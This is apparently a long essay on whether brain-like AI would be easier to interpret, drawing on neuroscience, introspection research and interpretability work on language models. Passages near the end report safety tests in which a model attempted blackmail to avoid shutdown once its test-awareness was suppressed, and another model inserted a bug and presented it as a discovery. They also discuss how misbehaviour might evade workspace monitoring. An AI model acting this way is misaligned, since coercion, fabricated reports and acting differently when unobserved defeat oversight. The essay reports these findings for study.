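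An experiment could test whether matching human similarity judgements makes networks easier to read or is only correlated with readability. Colin and colleagues suggest training networks on people's odd-one-out choices to make their features more readable, but they didn't try it. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that trains networks to match human similarity judgements and then tests whether people can read them better. Muttenthaler and colleagues have already trained several networks this way, so someone could run the pointing and naming tasks on the versions from before and after that training. Someone could also test the networks that Demircan and colleagues reweighted by making them learn new distinctions quickly, which would be even more relevant to brain-like AI. That training used no human judgements, so a gain in readability would be evidence that learning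 more as people do can make a network easier to read.

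## How readable the brain's own code is

If resembling the brain would make a machine readable, the brain itself should be readable. Neuroscientists have tried to read it for decades. They have found some cells that respond to things almost anyone could name, and many others that respond to combinations for which there is no ordinary word.

### Cells for one person

The best evidence for nameable cells comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place fine wires deep in a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and researchers can use the same wires to record cells while the patient looks at pictures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight patients. A unit was either one cell or several cells whose signals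 they could not separate.

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects, some chosen after an interview. Soon afterwards the researchers showed several different pictures of whatever had made a unit respond. In these later sessions 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of them responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

One cell fired at all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and barely responded to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Her photograph and her written name look nothing alike, so the cell's response must have depended on who they referred to.

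Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in this patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Its response matched what the patient thought the building was, which is what someone trying to read a mind would want to know.

Researchers now call such units concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses the term only for units that respond to one picture and to the written name of what it shows. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name.

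It's harder to be sure of a neuron's label than these examples suggest. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that fired in response to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The neuron also fired, more weakly, in response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. If the researchers hadn't tested Goldberg, they would have had no reason to doubt the label "Oprah Winfrey".

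Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought a cell might stand for more than one thing. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things, and they took finding effective pictures so quickly as another sign of this. If a patient knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responded to only one of them, 94 pictures should get responses from about 9 of the 993 units recorded, but 51 responded. Familiar pictures and units made of several cells could explain some of the difference, but many of these cells probably also respond to things the patient wasn't shown.

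According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a group of cells rather than a single cell represents each concept, and a face or a name activates part of the group, which then activates the rest. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures. The most readable cells anyone has found are therefore not essential to seeing what is in a picture, and they may mostly store memories of it.

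### Why a single meaning can save energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, offer a reason why brains might have cells that each represent a single thing. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. They show that, under certain conditions, each neuron represents only one thing in the code that uses the least energy.

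Suppose a rat's position in a corridor and the brightness of the light vary independently, each from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents position alone can drop by 1 from its baseline, so its baseline must be at least 1 because firing rates can't be negative. A neuron that responds to 0.8 × position − 0.6 × brightness drops by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 when position is at its lowest and brightness at its highest, so it needs a baseline of at least 1.4.

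Whittington and colleagues measure energy as average squared activity, which is

energy = variance + baseline².

If every position and brightness is equally likely, both neurons have a variance of 1/3. The plain neuron's energy use is then 1/3 + 1² = 1.33, and the mixed neuron's is 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29. The mixed neuron uses 72% more energy, entirely because its baseline is higher.

This depends on position and brightness being independent. If the light always got brighter as the rat moved along the corridor, the combination of extremes that requires a higher baseline would never occur. A pair of mixed neurons could then represent both variables with the same energy as a plain pair.

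A second theorem covers neurons that receive only a scrambled mixture of the underlying factors. The code that uses the least energy still separates the factors if it predicts the input perfectly and meets some further conditions. The published theorem contained an error, and the corrected version applies only to codes that are weighted sums of the factors. Brains do much that weighted sums cannot, and the evidence for more complicated codes comes from simulations.

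In those simulations, small networks separated six hidden factors only when they had all the constraints, including a penalty on strong connections. Rewarding the networks for keeping few units active did not have the same effect. When the input was a more complicated function of the factors, deep networks separated them only in their later layers.

The theory also makes sense of some puzzling results in rodents. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves, and object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to keep track of both location and objects. When the objects moved between tasks, the model developed separate grid and object-vector units. When the objects stayed in the same places, the grid-like pattern shifted towards them. Real grid cells sometimes shift towards rewards in this way, apparently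 when the animals run the same routes repeatedly.

The theory supports the reading premise more strongly for some concepts than for others. It predicts separate cells for categories that the rest of the brain needs to read out, which may explain the Aniston cell. But it gives less reason to expect a separate cell for a concept that rarely varies independently of others, such as betrayal, which nearly always comes with trust and often with friendship and secrecy.

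Whittington and colleagues added the constraints to an ordinary type of network that learns to reconstruct images, and it separated factors as well as specialised methods did, and often better. An engineer who wants units with single meanings could therefore use the same constraints without copying anything else about the cortex.

### Short wires and maps

Brains also have to fit inside skulls, and long nerve fibres take up space and energy. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark imitated this in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each unit of a network a position and added a cost to its training:

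wiring cost = λ × Σ |strength of connection| × length of connection,

where λ sets how much the cost counts. On small problems, such as calculating simple formulas, the trained networks split into modules that were visible in a drawing of the wiring. This is a real help to someone trying to find out which part does what. But a drawing that its makers can interpret is much weaker evidence than a test on other people, and the tasks were far simpler than anything involving betrayal.

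Other researchers place units on a sheet and train neighbours to respond alike. Such networks can develop patches for faces or places, roughly as the visual cortex does. An inspector can use a patch to decide where to look, but each unit in it need not have a single meaning. Two neighbouring units could be replaced by their sum and difference, as in the mixed machine, and the patch would remain. Pressure to limit wiring does more to discourage such mixing, since a later unit that needs only "animal" would need two connections to the mixed machine but one to the plain machine.

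As of October 2026, no published study seems to have compared how well people can name or locate features in networks of either kind with how well they can do so in otherwise identical networks. It is therefore unknown whether these designs make concepts easier to read.

### Why many neurons mix

Besides concept cells, neuroscientists often find neurons that respond to several things at once. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that when monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex become involved. If each cell could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of cells after learning two or three tasks. The cells must therefore take part in several tasks, and many behave differently depending on context. Fusi and colleagues call this mixed selectivity.

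It might seem a careless way to organise a brain, but some tasks require it. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, then a second picture, C or D. It should respond to A followed by C and to B followed by D, but not to A followed by D or B followed by C. Let x be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let y be 0 for C and 1 for D. A simple readout neuron adds up its inputs, so its total is

w₁x + w₂y + c.

The totals are c and w₁ + w₂ + c for the two correct pairs, and w₂ + c and w₁ + c for the two incorrect pairs. Both sets add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the two correct totals cannot both be higher than the two incorrect ones, and the readout neuron cannot do the task with any choice of weights.

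Adding one mixed neuron solves the problem. If it fires only when D follows B, its activity is xy, and the readout neuron can use

1 − x − y + 2xy,

which is 1 for both correct pairs and 0 for both incorrect ones.

Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and others argued in *Nature* in 2013 that the prefrontal cortex relies on neurons of this kind. MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* reports that a brain without them could learn only a handful of tasks in the Columbia group's computer model. Miller said the team noticed early on that many prefrontal neurons did not fit the traditional picture, in which each neuron carries one message.

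The mixed neuron in this example differs from the units of the mixed machine, which stored a sum and a difference. A readout neuron can already add and subtract, so sums and differences would not help it with the task. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* makes the same distinction. Weighted sums lack the computational advantages, and researchers have found little of that kind of mixing in recordings. An inspector therefore cannot expect to recover single-concept neurons from the prefrontal cortex just by rotating its activity.

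She could still describe one neuron as "D after B", but the number of possible combinations is a problem. Ten yes-or-no variables have 45 pairs and 120 triples. According to the review, the strength of each ingredient also varies from cell to cell, so the cells don't fall into clear categories.

Mixed selectivity resembles superposition in that single units respond to apparently unrelated things, so both will mislead an inspector who looks at one unit at a time. But superposition squeezes many features into few units, whereas mixed selectivity creates extra combinations of features for later neurons to use. In the fruit fly, for example, Whittington and colleagues describe a set of cells that expands its inputs about tenfold by nearly random mixing. A sparse autoencoder applied to a population with mixed selectivity might therefore correctly find the combinations and leave the inspector with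 thousands of features like "D after B".

Researchers haven't settled how much of the cortex works this way. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the experiments may partly cause the mixing, because heavily trained animals face only a few situations and can memorise each one. An animal that has to handle new combinations of familiar things may do better with separate neurons for each thing, and some studies have found separate groups of neurons for different tasks. If Whittington and colleagues are right, everyday human thought could be more readable than it appears from the monkey experiments. There are few neural recordings of people doing anything as complicated as negotiating a contract, so this is hard to check.

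### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Mixed neurons are one obstacle, and neuroscientists' tools may be another. These tools are hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answers, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and their connections as the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

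The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each of these carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to matter for that game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

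Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked something on the screen. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, although the pair knew that none of the five they examined was directly related to it. Similar responses lead researchers to name a brain cell after what makes it fire. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over areas of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brains, but these revealed little about how the chip works.

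Some methods did better. One estimated which areas of the chip influence which others, and it got several connections right and others wrong. Another condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognise those patterns only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with. They concluded that even with unlimited data, they had not come close to an engineering student's understanding of the chip.

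The comparison is unfair to neuroscience in one respect. The chip is general-purpose, so what is specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program rather than the transistors. A brain stores what it has learned largely in its connections, so recordings of its cells may reveal more. Jonas and Kording also used mostly classic methods and a narrow range of behaviour. Even so, the chip is much simpler than a brain, has no random noise, and could be inspected in full. It is a bad sign that plausible labels were wrong under such good conditions.

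### Reading language from brain scans

A decoder can learn from examples which patterns of brain activity go with which words, even if no one understands the brain's cells. The Decoder's *AI system reconstructs words from brain data* describes a 2023 study led by Jerry Tang at the University of Texas at Austin, in which three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. For each person, the researchers trained a model to predict the brain's response to the meaning of the words.

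For each new scan, a language model proposes possible continuations of a sentence, the model built for that person predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best fits the scan. The result usually captures the gist and sometimes the exact words. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the researchers could also identify which of five stories a person was imagining, and that the decoder roughly described silent films as people watched them.

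The decoder supports the reading premise more than the chip does, since people can evidently extract some meaning from a brain without understanding its code. But it worked only for the person it was trained on, and UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* describes the results for anyone else as unintelligible. Participants could also make their own results unusable by thinking about something else, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for checking what an AI is planning.

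The decoder failed on a second person because it lacked a way to convert that person's brain patterns into the first person's. A lack of shared concepts can't explain the failure, since two people who speak the same language share most of their everyday concepts. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, found a way to learn the conversion. They recorded both people's brain activity during the same stories or silent films, then fitted weighted sums that predicted activity in each small region of the first person's brain from the second person's activity. With these weights, they could convert a new scan of the second person into the first person's patterns and use the first person's decoder.

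They tried this on three people, treating each in turn as the new person and the other two as references. The existing decoders had learned from 10 hours of stories per reference person, and the conversion used 70 minutes of recordings:

| Decoder | Score (standard deviations above chance) |
|---|---|
| Trained on 10 hours from the same person | 15.3 |
| Transferred using stories | 9.2 |
| Transferred using silent films | 8.3 |

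The transferred decoders reached 60% and 54% of the score of a decoder trained on the same person. *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that stories and films worked about equally well for the conversion in most regions of the cortex. A new user needs about one hour of training instead of 16, according to the university in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025).

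The details are often wrong. In an example from Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*, the speaker in a story says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and doesn't know where she wants to be, except that it isn't there. The transferred decoder produced a sentence about a boring job that involved taking orders, and added that the speaker "worked on them every day". The gist is close, but someone inspecting a plan would need to know which parts the language model had made up.

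Even with transfer, data from the individual still matters. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and concluded that collecting more data from each person helps more than adding people. It also found that current decoders capture syntax better than meaning. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings taken from outside the skulls of 723 people as they read or listened, and likewise found that results consistently improved with more data.

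So even between two human brains, which are about as alike as any two thinking systems could be, someone has to learn the mapping. An artificial cortex would presumably differ more from a person's brain than another person's brain does. Engineers could try the same method by showing the machine and a person the same films and fitting a conversion, similar to the shared classifier Kaj Sotala suggested in 2015. This might work well for the gist of a story, though perhaps not for the details.

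### What complete access would add

Supporters of brain-like AI can reply that much of this difficulty comes from limited access to living human brains. Neuroscientists can place electrodes only where surgeons need them, may have just half an hour with a patient, and otherwise rely on scanners that blur together the activity of huge numbers of cells. Engineers could record every unit of an artificial cortex at every moment, replay the same experience a thousand times, and change any connection to see what happened.

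Much of this reply is right. With complete access, an engineer could test a supposed Aniston unit on a million pictures to see whether it also responded to Whoopi Goldberg or anything else in the set. She could increase the unit's activity and see whether the machine began to talk about Aniston. She could also collect the equivalent of 16 hours of scans quickly and without noise, and design tasks that isolate one function at a time. Jonas and Kording thought their experiments with disabled transistors would have been more informative with such tasks.

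Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip, and their labels were still misleading. More recordings would show exactly how a mixed neuron responds, but that response still wouldn't match a familiar concept. Complete access would remove most of the uncertainty about what the units do, but much less about what they mean.

Researchers can already record and alter every unit of an ordinary deep network, but people in experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues still struggled to predict how units would respond to anything but extreme pictures. Complete access to an artificial cortex would therefore leave researchers in roughly the same position as they are with ordinary networks, which brain-like AI is supposed to improve on. Any advantage in readability would have to come from the code itself, for example from pressure to save energy, which favours units with a single meaning. Engineers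 can impose that pressure on ordinary networks too.

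## What people can report about their own concepts

An engineer who could record every unit of an artificial cortex would still have to work out what the units mean. She might hope that her own mind would help, since a machine that thought as she does would use the concepts she uses. Sceptics reply that she can't inspect even her own concepts. Their objection has three steps:

1. People use their concepts without seeing how their brains represent them.
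2. So having a concept gives a person no knowledge of its code.
3. So sharing the concept with a machine gives her no knowledge of the machine's code either.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Aristotle presumably had concepts of dogs, debts and betrayals, but he thought the brain's purpose was to cool the blood. The third step seems to follow, but it matters only if reading a machine requires this kind of knowledge. People may be unaware only of their neurons, or they may also be wrong about which concepts they used to make a decision.

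### Reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson assumed that people can't see how their own memory works. They thought it would be absurd to ask someone whether he stores the meanings of animal names in a tree-like hierarchy. Someone asked for his mother's maiden name usually has the answer at once and can't say how he got it. They wanted to test the bolder claim that people also have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices.

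In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising that pair made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the words as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably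 had, but these reports were a poor guide to how many people the words had affected. Nobody reported an influence for some of the expected answers, while for others more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been affected.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying theories about what usually influences people. In a third experiment, students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who read the shorter version predicted almost the same thing, so giving this answer apparently didn't require introspection.

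These experiments are weaker than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people could have been right to think that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, goes further and argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. This argument has some merit, because a shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be describing her impression accurately. She would have to compare herself with dozens of other shoppers to find out that position caused it.

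In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when those they later claimed to have noticed are included.

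Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a switch, found those given after a switch as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations given after a switch mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the face the participant had chosen, so participants sometimes gave their real reasons despite the switch. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but been afraid to say so.

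Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and missed at least half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. But most people don't care much which of two jams or two strangers' faces they choose, and they may not form detailed reasons for such choices. Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can have specific and detailed intentions, but their results show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone had one.

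### Experts who couldn't state their rules

Engineers ran into a related problem when they built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system imitated a specialist, such as a doctor diagnosing infections, by applying hundreds of if-then rules. The specialists could make the diagnoses but often had trouble stating the rules they followed, a difficulty that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It often helped to run the program on a case and ask the specialist what was wrong with its answer, because specialists could recognise a mistake more easily than they could state a rule that would have prevented it.

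The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can know more than they can tell. Conjecture's plan to write out the steps of human reasoning would be limited in the same way wherever people don't know their own steps.

### What people get right

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices, either between two hypothetical homes to rent or between two real films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered.

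The researchers worked out the true weights from the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each home the value

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x is how good the home is on an attribute, w is how much the person cares about that attribute, and the home with the higher value wins. Suppose that home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Someone who puts a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen values A at about 0.72 and B at about 0.58, so she picks A. Someone with the opposite weights values A at 0.33 and B at 0.85, and picks B. After 100 choices, the weights that best explain a person's decisions are fairly clear. The researchers also fitted models of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest.

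For the average participant, the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without such people were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

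These figures surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

The participants might still have worked out their weights as an outsider would, from their choices and general knowledge of what people want in a home. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were roughly 0.63 for homes, 0.17 lower than the participants', and 0.32 for films, 0.25 lower. The participants evidently knew something the observers didn't. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, though they can't rule out that people relied on memories of earlier choices or private theories about their own tastes.

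These results are compatible with the stocking study. Participants saw every attribute named in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas shoppers didn't think of position as a reason to buy stockings. People may report fairly well on the considerations they deliberately weigh, but badly on influences they would never count as considerations. Even with the tables, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more introspective weren't reliably more accurate.

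None of this challenges the first step of the objection. A participant can know how much she cares about kitchens without knowing how her brain represents a kitchen. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can introspect the lower-level details of how they choose. But a participant may be a decent judge of which of her concepts affected a decision.

### Recognising a concept from outside

An inspector studies a machine from outside, with a complete record of its activity, rather than by introspection, so she doesn't need to know a code in advance. Her own concepts help her recognise what the activity goes with. For example, if one feature of a network is active for a photograph of a spaniel, a recording of a bark and the word "poodle", but not for cats or wolves, anyone who has the concept "dog" can suggest a name for it.

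She can also start from the concept and use labelled examples to find its direction, as with the mixed machine. Both methods depend on her ability to apply the concept, so it doesn't matter that she can't describe how she applies it. Likewise, the volunteers whose scans were used to train brain decoders didn't need to know anything about their neurons.

The third step of the objection can therefore be true without making shared concepts useless, because people need shared concepts to read a feature from the examples that activate it. Someone who had never heard of chess could look at every position that activated a feature for "checkmate" and see only carved pieces on squares. Colin and colleagues found that networks were easier to read when their coarse similarities matched people's, which is at least consistent with this.

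Recognition has limits, though. Clear examples of betrayal are hard to collect, and people can misread examples with confidence, as Colin and colleagues found.

The switched photographs suggest how this could happen. People who readily explain a choice they never made might just as readily explain why a set of pictures fits a label someone else suggested. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels of some features and counting how many inspectors noticed. Colin and colleagues' pointing task offers some protection, because a person using a wrong label should soon make wrong predictions, even if they can always explain why the label fits.

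The objection does defeat a different way of reading a machine, which is to rely on empathy. An inspector who assumes that the machine thinks as she does might imagine herself in its place and attribute her own reasons to it, but she would often be wrong about what her own reasons were. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm, and half saw him being cold and rigid. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent irritating, and they said that disliking the accent had made them like him less. In fact, disliking him had made them dislike his accent.

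A human-like AI that selects teachers could have the same bias. It would mark down a candidate's accent because it had already formed a low opinion of him. An inspector who put herself in its place would conclude that the accent had lowered its opinion, and the AI might say the same if she asked. They would both be wrong in the same way because they were alike. Someone could discover the mistake without any empathy by keeping the accent constant and changing the candidate's manner.

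### Asking the machine

An inspector who can't find a concept herself might ask the machine what it is thinking, but people's explanations of their own thinking suggest that its answer could be unreliable. An AI built to think as people do could inherit the habit of inventing reasons afterwards, and one that learned to explain itself from human examples would have learned partly from people who did this, like the stocking shoppers. This adds to the problem with Jacob Cannell's speech module, which would learn to produce sentences that people accept.

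Researchers can test a machine's reports in a way that they can't test people's, by putting a concept into its activity and seeing whether the report changes. In experiments reported in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, told models that they might have implanted a thought, added the pattern for a concept to the models' activity on some trials, and asked what they noticed. The models sometimes named the concept, though far from reliably. This is introspection in the sense of reporting through access, because on those trials the model had no behaviour of its own from which to infer the answer.

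In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified a part of the models' activity on which such reports depend. A language model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The researchers, also at Anthropic, wanted to know which patterns in a middle layer dispose the model to say a given word, either immediately or later. If **h** is the activity in the middle layer and **h**_final is the activity in the last one, they calculated

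J = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**,

which is how much a small change in **h** alters the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged over a thousand texts. The model's ordinary last step, which turns final activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary, then gives

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**)),

where W is the model's own table for converting activity into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top few words describe what is in the middle layer. Averaging matters because it removes effects that depend on one particular text. What remains is the model's general readiness to say a word, whether or not it ever does.

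For example, someone can ask a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it shows up in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

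The researchers compare these word patterns to a "global workspace". According to a prominent theory in neuroscience, most brain processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who have long worked on this theory, questioned one of the researchers over several rounds before the work came out. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the work changed partly in response to their questions.

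Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model's reports depend on the workspace by splitting its representation of a concept into word patterns and everything else. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one of the two parts for the matching part from a different sport. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials when they swapped the word patterns, but on only 5% when they swapped the rest. The smaller effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the workspace.

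Word patterns would be expected to control reports, since the researchers looked for patterns that make a model produce certain words. It is more interesting that the model also uses these patterns to reason silently, as in the spider example. This means the reports have some connection to the model's reasoning, and we can't assume the same of the reasons people gave for choosing stockings.

### How much the workspace covers

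The workspace is a small part of the model's activity, but it can have a large effect. Typically about 25 word patterns are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. According to Anthropic's summary, the workspace is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

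One experiment shows how a report can come apart from the processing it seems to describe. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the word pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
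| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. After the swap, the model called the language French but kept writing in Spanish, so it must have kept other information about the language that it didn't use in its report. The model also breaks lines of text at about the right length without any numbers appearing in the workspace. When someone asks for the length of a line, numbers appear there, and changing them changes the answer but not where the model breaks its lines.

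The workspace is still useful to an inspector. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace as the model read the scenario, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that this was a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The researchers had found a concept inside the model, named it and shown that it affected the model's behavior, which is most of what makes a concept readable.

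Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the workspace, as writing in Spanish does. The method also finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single piece, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are connected, so a reader who sees "executive", "affair" and "leverage" has to guess who has leverage over whom. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists.

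An inspector can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. As of October 2026, this text is useful evidence of what a model is thinking, but not a complete or dependable record. Some of the thinking seems to happen in the text itself. Suppressing the workspace hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. But in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the workspace before the model had written anything that hinted at deception.

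Training may be able to tie reports and reasoning more closely together. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its workspace. Removing those patterns undid much of the improvement. Teaching a model what to say about itself can therefore change the concepts it reasons with, which is more promising than a speech module that only learns to sound convincing. But training a model to give reassuring reports might also change the evidence an inspector would use to check them.

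These findings offer less support for brain-like AI than the comparison with human awareness might suggest. The workspace appeared in ordinary language models, which lack the recurrent loops that the theory associates with the workspace in the brain. Its contents are also easy to name because the models learned from human writing and produce words. The same method would find no names in an artificial cortex that had learned without language, because its activity could not make any word more likely. If engineers later taught it to speak, they could read the concepts it had learned to put into words, but not necessarily the ones it used before.

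## The case that a learned cortex-like world model would be opaque

An artificial cortex might learn a great deal about the world before anyone tried to match its concepts to words. Steven Byrnes, who has written about this in unusual detail, expects that engineers who looked inside it at that point would find a huge unlabelled structure. His reasoning starts with a theory of how the brain gets its knowledge.

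### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes says in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that a system learns from scratch if it starts out useless and becomes useful only by learning. A deep network with random starting weights fits this description, and so does a blank flash drive, since nobody can get information out of it before putting some in.

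Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, cerebellum and striatum. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. He calls it the steering subsystem because it supplies innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to these drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis. Its author may have been receptive to the account, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised signals for training different parts of the cortex.

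In a cortex that learns from scratch, the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes would still call the cortex a from-scratch learner if it had 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The learning part of its brain would have to find out how to sing it by trial and error.

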